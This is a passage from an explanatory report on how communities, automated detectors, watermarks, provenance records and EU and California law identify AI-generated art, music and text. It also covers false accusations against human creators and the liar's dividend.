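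Another artist, Johanna Tarkela, faced an accusation based on a "detection site" result, and people were repeating the accusation as fact. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Tarkela asked people to look up an artist and compare the disputed picture with the artist's portfolio before making an accusation. That is good advice when the artist has a settled style, but the comparison would have counted against Araizumi.

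Automated labelling systems make similar mistakes, though these don't always cause the same harm. In 2026 YouTube's system labelled a handmade stop-motion film by an animator called Tiny Grandma as AI-generated. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the film went viral because of the error, but most wrongly accused artists can't expect the same.

#### Drawing on trial

Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese community in which people pay artists for anime-style pictures in *But Can You Draw It Live?*. Members said that layer files and process videos had become easier to fake and so less credible as proof that an artist hadn't used AI. A video could even make matters worse for the artist. One accuser dismissed a recording because it started with finished line work and showed no rough draft.

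The community tries to settle these disputes with the *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet. The accuser and the artist each give money to an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. The accuser usually sets a subject similar to the disputed picture, often revealing it only once the stream has begun. The artist then draws for about two hours while viewers watch. Recognised artists and experienced customers then vote on whether the disputed picture involved AI, and the intermediary pays the winner.

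Drawing live shows whether someone can draw, but not whether they used AI for the disputed work. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, while an honest artist may draw badly in front of hundreds of strangers. Some accused artists avoided ordinary corrections for fear that redrawing a line would look suspicious. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the result. Another thought finishing a drawing by hand would be enough to win, and only learned otherwise after losing.

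Accusers won most of these bets. One participant estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves this way. Another thought this was because people seldom challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. The trials may also favour accusers. Shen and colleagues did not independently know how the disputed pictures were made. Only three of their 17 interviewees had been accused, and none of those three had won a vote. The study is much better evidence of how accusations affect the accused than of how often accusations are wrong.

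Losing the stake usually hurt artists less than what followed, which included blacklists, lost commissions and campaigns to strip them of their platform certification. Refusing to take part could look like guilt, though one accuser pointed out that many artists are socially anxious. An 18-year-old artist whose bet was cancelled reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case for insult. Her experience shows that punishment can begin before any verdict, though it doesn't establish whether she used AI.

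### Who is accused more often?

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman tested whether a writer's apparent identity affects how much readers suspect the writer of using AI. They showed Americans press releases attributed to freelancers with invented names and photographs. Each participant read two texts from each of two groups of freelancers, one in an ordinary style and one meant to sound like AI.

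| Freelancers compared | Share suspected of using AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Yes |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | No |
| Men with East Asian names and white American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Yes, but not in a fuller analysis that included writing style |

The gap between men and women appeared mainly in the texts meant to sound like AI. Style can't explain the difference for East Asian names, because both groups appeared equally often in both styles. But that difference depends on the choice of analysis, so it is weak evidence of bias.

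The experiment also tested reactions to a name, not to a non-native writer's English. The evidence on non-native English mostly concerns software. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes that early studies found automated detectors biased against non-native speakers. An accuser who relies on such a detector may repeat its bias, but that doesn't show that human readers share it.

For every group, participants rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI, and at about 40 when they strongly did. Some of that drop may have another cause, since a reader who finds a text dull may both suspect AI and prefer to hire someone else.

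Evidence about people with an unusual style comes mainly from cases and interviews. People told Shen and colleagues that some human styles attract false accusations because they resemble AI pictures, and that a sudden change of style looks suspicious. Newcomers seemed more likely to be accused and to know less about the rules used to judge them. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) reports that public accusations of being a bot have been rising on social media, but that research has shown little about who receives them.

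### Complaints from Wikipedia

Some Wikipedia editors say the site's campaign against AI text has treated them unfairly, but the available accounts give only their side.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years' experience reports being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly their own work. The editor complained to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which dismissed the case, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which rejected it without giving a reason.

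The same editor points to a dispute over the article on Fern Cave in California. The editor says that the article's author had to deny four times having used AI, and that the accuser put invisible text in a message to catch the author pasting it into a chatbot, but this turned up nothing. The editor also mentions reports that several editors left German Wikipedia after unfair accusations, without saying how many.

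Before the vote on German Wikipedia's AI ban, opponents argued that no criteria were strong enough to serve as proof, so there was no way to define a procedure for violations, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. The ban passed anyway, and The Decoder reports that repeat offenders can be permanently blocked. Innocent editors could therefore be blocked by mistake, as well as having their text deleted.

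### The liar's dividend

False suspicion can also help the guilty. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can gain by calling it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this the *liar's dividend*. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war-crimes trials, where a commander might say that someone had cloned the voice giving an unlawful order. The claim can help the defence even if the judges reject it.

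Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of a real political scandal and then read an invented response from the politician. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents. When people had only read about the scandal, calling the story fake won the politician more support than apologising or saying nothing. It mostly failed when they had seen a video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video experiments.

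Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, the politicians' leadership ratings averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

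These results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared the false deepfake claim only with an apology that admitted the drunkenness, whereas the earlier video experiments had no apology condition. Some of the difference in leadership ratings may therefore come from the apology lowering them rather than the claim raising them. The claim made people more likely to think the clip was manipulated, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points). The German participants were also unlikely to know the politicians, while about half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers.

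A case from Sudan suggests that a bad reputation can make it harder to pass off real media as fake. A public figure named Ardol dismissed a recording as an AI deepfake, arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared reactions to Ardol's post with reactions to a post containing a real deepfake. It found that people trusted Ardol's post less, and many cited his reputation. With only one post of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the person making it.

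None of these studies tested what happens when ordinary viewers, rather than the person in the recording, call it fake. If a forum mistakenly calls a real recording of a politician fake, the politician could support a denial by citing people with no obvious stake in the matter.

### Is the suspicion justified?

Communities have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Customers who pay for hand-drawn art lose money and feel cheated when they receive something else, and volunteers spend hours removing text that took seconds to generate. Platforms often can't determine whether AI was used, while a person who used it could prevent the dispute by disclosing it in a sentence. Some of the people Shen and colleagues interviewed saw the drawing trials mainly as a deterrent, and one said that public scrutiny "does more good than harm".

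But people who disclose AI use are often penalized for it. Shen and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents would not pay as much for AI art as for human work. Posts labeled as AI can also be removed. In the art subreddits that banned AI, only 8.6% of newcomers whose first post was openly AI-generated were still posting images a month later, compared with 17.8% in forums with no such rule. These penalties explain why asking people to disclose AI use won't end deception, though they don't excuse it.

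An innocent person has nothing to disclose, so making disclosure easy doesn't protect people from false accusations. Accusers also rarely face consequences for their mistakes. In *Tried by Algorithm*, Foster makes this argument about *Shy Girl* and calls the process unfair whether or not its author used AI. Foster, who writes with AI tools, also describes an artist who left social media in 2025 after a viral accusation that proved false, but doesn't name the artist or the accuser.

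The threat of being accused of using AI can also discourage honest work. Artists have a reason to keep drawing in their old style if they know a new one may bring an accusation.

### Rules that make accusations fairer

In its guide, Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup tells editors to check when someone added a suspicious passage before tagging it. Text from before 2023 is almost certainly not AI-generated, and suspicious passages turn out to be that old "startlingly often", according to the guide. The project also tells editors to link to the edit in question so that others can check the evidence, and never to accuse anyone based only on a detector's result. If a message on a discussion page looks generated, editors should first ask its author to make the argument in their own words.

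Requiring independent checks to agree also protects people from false accusations, but it misses more AI work. Suppose one check catches 80% of AI work and wrongly flags 20% of human work. If a community acts only when two such checks agree, and their errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 4% of human work but catch only 64% of AI work. Looking for strange hands and searching for the picture's source in AI galleries are nearly independent checks.

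In the drawing bets, the accuser loses money if the vote clears the artist. That should discourage careless accusations, but artists sometimes proposed high stakes to scare off challengers, so the rule favours people who can afford to bet. Agreeing on fixed terms in writing would have helped the artist who learned the winning condition only after losing.

Shen and colleagues found that the community put considerable effort into identifying and punishing suspected AI users but had few ways to repair the reputations of artists it had falsely accused.

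## Are automated detectors more accurate or faster than communities?

Forum members who can't agree whether a picture or text is AI-generated often run it through an automated detector, and a few platforms run one on every upload. When the material resembles their training examples, the best detectors make far fewer mistakes than the forum r/RealOrAI did. But some of them miss nearly all AI-generated material of unfamiliar kinds, and users can't tell from the score when this is happening.

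### How a detector reaches a verdict

A developer trains a detector on items known to be human-made and items known to be AI-generated. The software adjusts its internal numbers until the two groups get different scores, for example near 0 for human items and near 1 for AI ones. Scores for new items rarely separate this clearly, so the developer also picks a threshold and treats every score above it as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI items but also wrongly flags more human ones.

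*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) used a small practice set to choose thresholds for four music detectors, aiming to catch as many AI tracks as possible while flagging no more than 5% of human ones. One detector, CLAM, gave its maximum score to so many human tracks that the only threshold within the limit caught nothing. At its usual threshold of 0.5, CLAM caught 89% of AI tracks but also flagged 94% of human ones, and changing the threshold couldn't fix this because its scores didn't separate the two groups.

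### Music

Music generators typically build a compressed version of a sound and then expand it in steps to full quality. Each step leaves faint extra energy at regular frequencies. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a paper co-written by Deezer researchers, give the pattern for one step. If it multiplies a sampling rate f by k, the number of peaks, spaced f apart, is:

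⌊k ÷ 2⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. A step that raises 4 kHz to 16 kHz therefore leaves three peaks, at 0, 4 and 8 kHz. Several steps together leave a denser pattern, which depends on the generator's design and not on the songs it was trained on. A Deezer scientist told the BBC that the pattern can show which program made a song.

Deezer's published method averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth background and keeps the narrow peaks between 5 and 16 kHz. A simple statistical model then weighs those peaks. The method doesn't consider the tune, the lyrics or whether the singer exists.

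#### What Deezer reports

Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, and they made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports 30,000 a day in September 2025 and a 44% share of deliveries by April 2026. These figures are based on the tracks that Deezer's detection tool flags, so they include its false alarms and omit the AI tracks it misses.

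Deezer's research director said its AI-music detector was 99.8% accurate in the company's own tests, according to TechRadar's *Deezer just gave Spotify a great opportunity*. Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page, lists a false-positive rate below 0.01%. At that rate, a day with 90,000 new human-made tracks would produce fewer than nine wrong flags, compared with 1,800 at a rate of 2%.

The difference also matters for one of Deezer's findings. In November 2026 Deezer announced that 57% of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none. If each library held 1,000 human-made tracks and errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one track in about 10% of libraries. A rate of 0.1% would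 do so in about 63%, which is more than Deezer found. The finding therefore depends on the tool's false-positive rate being nearly as low as the company states.

#### What outside tests found

Nobody outside Deezer seems to have published a test of the production tool, but two research groups have tested the published method. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, retrained it on music from ten generators and then tested it on other tracks from the same generators. On ten-second excerpts, it missed 2.8% of AI tracks and flagged 2.0% of human ones. On 30-second excerpts, it missed 1.2% of AI tracks and flagged 0.7% of human ones.

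Results were much worse when the researchers left one generator out of the training and tested the detector on that one.

| Generator left out of training | Share of its tracks missed |
|---|---|
| Suno | 1.7% |
| Udio | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 97.3% |

A platform can fix this by retraining its detector once it has examples from the new generator. Until then, it will probably miss most of that generator's songs, and its statistics won't show that it is missing them.

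The detectors also mislabeled some unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues ran them on 8,672 tracks uploaded to a free archive before 2010. Deezer's method wrongly flagged 5.6% of the tracks as AI-generated. Another detector, ResNet18+Spec, flagged 71.6%, although it had made almost no errors in the main test. It had evidently learned to rely on features of the human recordings in its training set that had little to do with being human-made.

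Oh got lower scores for the public version of Deezer's method, which caught 62% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 7% of real ones. It caught 97% of the Suno tracks but only 33% of tracks from a collection of other generators. On real music, it flagged 2% of tracks from the free archive and 21% of a few dozen web recordings chosen because they were hard to classify. Oh warns that the public version is not the tool Deezer uses, so although the two studies show how the method fails, they can't confirm or refute the company's figures.

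Simple edits can also hide an AI track from a detector. Playing a song 10% faster moves a peak from 8 kHz to 8.8 kHz, so it no longer matches the pattern the detector checks for. In Liu and colleagues' test, the published method missed 93.6% of AI tracks after changes of pitch and speed. Dugelay and colleagues handle speed changes by plotting frequency on a logarithmic scale. A speed change then shifts every peak by the same distance, since log(1.1f) = log f + log 1.1, and the software can slide a template along until it fits. On Suno v5 songs played at altered speeds, this raised the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall) from 0.675 to 0.986. When the pitch was shifted but the song's length stayed the same, the F1 score was only 0.279.

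#### Musicians on the wrong side of the threshold

Commercial detectors vary widely in accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' test, Ircam Amplify flagged 9% of human tracks as AI-generated and missed 29% of AI ones. Resemble AI, a company known mainly for detecting fake speech, flagged 71% of human tracks.

TuneCore, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, questioned the American band Zao about AI use before an April 2026 release. According to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), the band published its recording files but at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the decision. Dancehall veteran Papa Michigan responded to a TuneCore flag by posting footage or pictures of the studio and the musicians, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026). King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat an estimate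 such as "93% human" as a verdict.

Listeners make the same mistake without software. The musician Lee Neitzel remade a song first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for their opinion. 凤凰网 reports that about 10% of them brought up AI. One song isn't enough to estimate a general false-positive rate for listeners, but nobody had asked these people to look for AI.

### Text

Text has no equivalent of those frequency peaks, so a text detector must rely on patterns in the wording. Pangram's developers train it on human texts paired with closely matching AI ones, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The close matches should keep Pangram from relying on topic. To label a new text, Pangram divides it into segments, scores each one and combines the scores.

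Pangram and GPTZero, which make AI detectors, both claim near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a paper critical of using detectors on students, cites Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI text and GPTZero's claim of 99.76% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

A small independent test supports them on easy material. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts and 200 fully AI-written ones from recent models through both detectors, and neither made a mistake. But with only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts also came from a well-known public collection, which either company could have used to tune its detector.

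Real newspaper articles were harder to classify, or at least produced more disagreement between detectors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human.

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

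The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right when they disagreed. But if every article has one correct label, at least one detector must have been wrong on at least 5.9% of them. For that detector, near-perfect accuracy on clean test texts didn't carry over to these articles.

#### Edited and mixed writing

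Some of those newspaper articles may have had no single correct label, because a person wrote them and a model revised them, or the reverse. Both detectors have a "mixed" label for such texts, but it is much less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so almost any flag was a false alarm. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts, and Pangram's rose sharply when they counted "mixed" labels.

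A community that bans only fully generated text can therefore use these tools with fewer false accusations than one that bans any AI help. Some peer-review policies let reviewers of scientific papers use a language model to polish their reviews but not to write them. According to a study of these policies, they are currently not enforceable.

Detection is harder on Wikipedia because people often use models to change a paragraph or two. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), presented at that year's WikiNLP workshop, tests detectors on such tasks. It compares texts written before ChatGPT's release with counterparts produced by four models in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Half the texts in each comparison were written by humans, so guessing would score 50%.

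Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged 78%, while "zero-shot" detectors, which use a general language model's behaviour without such training, averaged 58%. The trained detectors' performance varied widely with the kind of edit, as the English results show.

| What the model did, in English | Average accuracy of trained detectors |
|---|---|
| Summarised an article for its opening section | 90% |
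| Wrote the first paragraph of a new section | 85% |
| Made a biased paragraph neutral | 77% |
| Made a biased sentence neutral | 61% |

In the last task, the models imitated human editors, who had deleted 14% of the words and added 7% on average when making English sentences neutral. The two or three words altered in a sentence are hardly enough for a detector to identify a style. Quaremba and colleagues tested only open detectors, not Pangram or GPTZero, and the AI text came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini. Their results give no error rate for Wiki Education's use of Pangram on whole articles, but they suggest caution about using any detector on single sentences.

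The five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study also made almost no mistakes as a group, so the best human readers and the best detectors may be about equally accurate on fully generated articles. But hardly any forum has five such readers available for every post.

### Images, video and chatbots

Deezer's method relies on an upsampling fault that researchers first noticed in generated images, where it leaves a faint checkerboard. Image detectors that rely on such patterns should have the same weaknesses as the music detectors. Resizing a picture stretches a regular pattern much as speeding up a song moves its peaks, and social platforms routinely resize and compress what people post. Converting tracks to MP3 raised the share that Deezer's method missed from 2.8% to 12.3%, and Ircam Amplify's from 29% to 64%. A picture saved and reshared several times has been through more than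 one such conversion. These percentages don't apply to pictures or video, though, because each medium loses different detail.

Many people skip specialised detectors and ask a chatbot, which is convenient on X because Grok answers in the thread. In Chrysidis and colleagues' test, a version of Grok wrongly flagged about one in five authentic images. If 50 of 1,000 images were AI-generated and Grok caught them all, it would also wrongly flag about 190 authentic images, so only about 21% of the images it flagged would be AI-generated.

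Chatbots can do much better on some material. In the 2026 portrait study, the leading models beat young adults. The study is one of the few fair comparisons of chatbots and people, because both judged the same portraits. It doesn't show that a chatbot can judge a blurred street scene that has been shared across three social networks.

### Speed and coverage

Software is far faster than communities once it has the file. Liu and colleagues timed their detectors on one high-end graphics processor. At those speeds, Deezer's method would score 180,000 tracks, roughly a peak day's deliveries, in about 11 seconds, and the slowest detector would take about 13 minutes. Fetching and preparing the audio would add to both times.

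A community can't start checking an item until somebody comes across it. Listeners took 20 days to flag The Velvet Sundown, and half of the AI images that received a Community Note waited more than 11 hours for the first one. Most AI tracks on Deezer never reach a listener who could flag them, since fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of streams. A tool that scans at upload checks those tracks too. This matters because, by Deezer's count, up to 85% of the streams on AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and the bots behind such streams don't report suspicious songs.

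A detector can scan music quickly without warning listeners quickly, however. Most of The Velvet Sundown's audience was on Spotify, where Deezer's label didn't appear. In June 2026, Deezer launched a checker for playlists on all the major streaming platforms (Deezer, 2026), so suspicious listeners on other services can now use its detector themselves.

Detectors also lag after a new generator is released, until they are next retrained. During that time, people may notice something odd about the generator's output, but they may also not know what to look for.

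None of these content detectors can recognise an invented person, because they examine only a file. Neither of the two that Wired tried on Margaux Blanchard's article flagged it. Software that analyses how accounts behave may do better, as Reddit's removal of 21 accounts used in the Zurich experiment suggests.

### Letting software choose what people check

The most useful division of labour so far is for software to select items and people to investigate them. Wiki Education's review is the best practical example. Staff took a month to check the articles that Pangram had flagged, and at that pace checking every article would have taken about 17 times as long. Reading the cited sources also gave staff grounds for removing text without having to prove who wrote it. The drawback is that nobody read the articles Pangram had not flagged.

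Having a community check a detector's flags might make them more accurate. As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are AI-generated and that a detector performs as well as Deezer's method did in Liu and colleagues' main test. It would flag about 49 of the AI items and 19 of the human ones, so 72% of its flags would be right. If a forum as accurate as r/RealOrAI then had to agree, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 39 AI items and six human ones would remain flagged. The share of correct flags would rise to 86%, but the forum would have rejected ten AI items that the detector caught. These error rates come from different media, and the two sets of mistakes may overlap, so the real gain could be much smaller.

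Dugelay and colleagues also recommend human review, because a false flag can do a musician lasting financial and reputational harm. Human review would have given Zao someone to talk to, but their paper didn't test whether it reduces false flags.

### The figures side by side

The percentages below can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different items and different kinds of test. The challenges on r/RealOrAI were probably harder than ordinary posts, and Deezer reported its own production figures. "Accuracy" is the share of all items judged correctly, while "caught" is the share of AI items detected, so neighbouring cells may measure different things.

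| Method | Accuracy or share caught | Human or real items wrongly flagged | Speed | Coverage | Can it explain a verdict? | Can it recognise an invented person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI | 80% caught | 33% | Depends on replies | Items people post there | Yes, though the reasons may be wrong | Sometimes, if members search |
| Five experienced readers, voting | 299 of 300 articles right | None of 150 | Reading time | Texts given to them | Yes | Not from the text alone |
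| Community Notes | Unknown | Unknown | Median of 11–12 hours to a first note on AI media | Posts that contributors choose | Yes, usually with a link | Yes, if a contributor investigates |
| Deezer's tool, company figures | 99.8% accuracy | Below 0.01% | Can scan at upload | All deliveries to Deezer | Partly; the pattern can point to a generator | No |
| Deezer's published method, tested by Liu and colleagues | 97% caught; 3–99% for generators left out of training | 2%; 5.6% on older music | Under a millisecond per track, once loaded | Any audio file | Partly, by showing the peaks | No |
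| Pangram, in *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 of 200 caught | None of 200 | Not measured | Texts someone submits | Partly, with scores for segments | No |
| Open trained text detectors, tested by Quaremba and colleagues | 78% accuracy | Not given separately | Not measured | Texts someone submits | Little beyond a score | No |
| A version of Grok, tested by Chrysidis and colleagues | Depends on the images | About 20% | On request | Images people ask about | Yes, though the reasons may be wrong | Not tested |

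## Can watermarks and provenance records do the job instead?

Watermarks and provenance records need less guesswork than automated detectors, because the company behind a generator marks each file at creation. If the mark survives, anyone with the right tool can find it in seconds. But marks often disappear before a file reaches the viewer, and some generators never add them.

### What a C2PA record contains

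Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a collapsed seaside pier. Software that follows the C2PA standard writes a few statements about the file, such as which tool made it and that the tool used AI. It then computes a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The software signs the statements and the hash with the generator company's secret key, and attaches them to the file with a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

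If someone later brightens the sky in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record with its own hash and signature. The new record describes the change and refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

To check the picture, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the record on a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The record named Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

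A valid provenance record shows that the signer vouched for the statements in it and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the picture shows a real event, because a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is AI-generated, since many real pictures never had one.

A provenance record cannot show that a persona is a real person. Someone could use a stranger's portrait for an invented singer, and the portrait could still carry a valid record from the camera that took it.

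### How a SynthID watermark works

Google's SynthID uses two neural networks trained together. One marks a picture by making changes too small to see, and the other looks for those changes and produces a score. Google sets the threshold for a match.

The version for text is easier to work through by hand. In a simplified form, the language model draws two candidates for each next word. A secret key assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1 that looks random, and the candidate with the higher number wins. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. If the model draws the same word twice, there is nothing to choose between and the chance is one in two. If the candidates differ half the time, the expected share of 1s is:

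0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

A detector that has the key counts the 1s. A watermarked text of 200 words should have about 125, and a human text about 100. A human text would reach 125 by chance less than once in 3,000 times. A watermarked text of 20 words should have 12 or 13, but a human text of that length would have at least 13 about 13% of the time. Google's actual method gets more evidence by running many such rounds for each word, but short comments are still hard to mark reliably, as are predictable passages, where the model has little choice of words.

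Other companies are adopting watermarks too. OpenAI now embeds SynthID in material from its tools, according to the European Broadcasting Union's guide to public checkers (EBU, 2026). Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

A SynthID match shows that a participating company's tool generated or altered the content, but it doesn't show that the content is fake. A photographer might use Google's AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, and the edited picture could carry the watermark. A forum that treated every match as proof of fakery would wrongly accuse that photographer.

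### One picture, from creation to repost

Suppose the pier picture came from ChatGPT, so it starts with both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The record can disappear when the person who generated the picture saves it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept a video's record, but "Save as" produced a copy without it. The Washington Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight platforms, and all eight removed the record.

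The watermark lasts longer because it is in the pixels, but it can also fail. EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-generated image when it was photographed on a screen. EBU also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's checker, which uses a different watermark, missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

| Stage | C2PA record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Present | Present |
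| Saving | Depends on how the person saves the file | Survives |
| Upload | Often removed, though the platform may read it first | Usually survives, but heavy compression can damage it |
| Screenshot | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | May survive |
| Cropping and reposting | Still missing | May become too weak to detect |
| Photograph of a screen | Lost | May be undetectable |

People can also remove either signal deliberately.

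By the time a suspicious forum member sees the picture of the pier, it may be a screenshot of a repost. The provenance record would then be gone and only the watermark could remain, although an intact record would have given more detail about how the picture was made. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies generally requires both because no single technique is enough, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

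### How often platforms show a label

A platform can read a file's marks on upload and label it for viewers, so they don't have to check it themselves. Tests suggest that this often fails. When the Washington Post tested platforms with one clip in October 2025, only YouTube disclosed anything about the clip's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see the label "Altered or synthetic content". One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms label AI content.

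Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 on more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

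Some of the failures began with the generators. Meta didn't seem to add C2PA records to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it helps run the coalition behind the standard. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a post by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The system can evidently work when the generator adds the records and the platform uses them to label content.

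These shares are a form of recall, but they probably overstate how much AI content platforms label. The second test used tools from three companies that have promised to mark their output. If half the AI posts on a platform came from such tools, and the platform labelled 67% of those and none of the rest, it would label about a third overall. The counts also cover only AI items, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly label real ones.

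Deezer's labels depend on its detector rather than on watermarks. Platforms can also rely on uploaders to disclose AI use, but people who intend to deceive won't disclose it. The avatars of Trump supporters on TikTok, for example, were unlabelled.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to mark text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in late July gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Companies that break the marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The extension ended only days ago, so nobody has had time to measure the full rule's effect.

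A separate rule requires people and organisations that use generators to label deepfakes visibly, and the invisible mark added by the generator doesn't count. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the rule doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. A private individual who posts a fake of a politician therefore has no duty under the Act to label it, unless they regularly earn money from such posts.

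The Commission's definition of a deepfake includes people who could plausibly exist, so it might cover The Velvet Sundown's band photographs if their makers earn money from the project. The rule for text is narrower. It covers only text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, and exempts text that has had proper human review or is under editorial control. It would probably not cover a novel such as *Shy Girl*, even if a model had written every word, or a freelancer's AI-written article that an editor had properly reviewed.

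Providers must also design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, must disclose whom they are acting for, according to the Commission guidelines summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Disclosure could help against AI personas, but it is required only when the system communicates with people directly, so the rule may not cover someone who copies a chatbot's comments into a forum.

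The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for companies that make generators, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the image generator Midjourney or the music generator Suno. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. Technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the extension ended, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

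#### California

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, where technically feasible, and to offer a free tool for checking them. It does not cover text. An amendment on 30 September extended the law from generators with more than a million monthly users to any publicly accessible in the state, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The amendment also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

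The state's rules for large platforms, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. Platforms must check for provenance data, tell users if it identifies a file as AI-generated, and let them inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly remove it. If platforms comply, the pier picture's record should survive its first upload.

It still wouldn't survive a screenshot. The law doesn't require platforms to act on signals that don't follow a widely adopted standard, so they may be able to ignore a company's own watermark.

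### What public checkers change for volunteers

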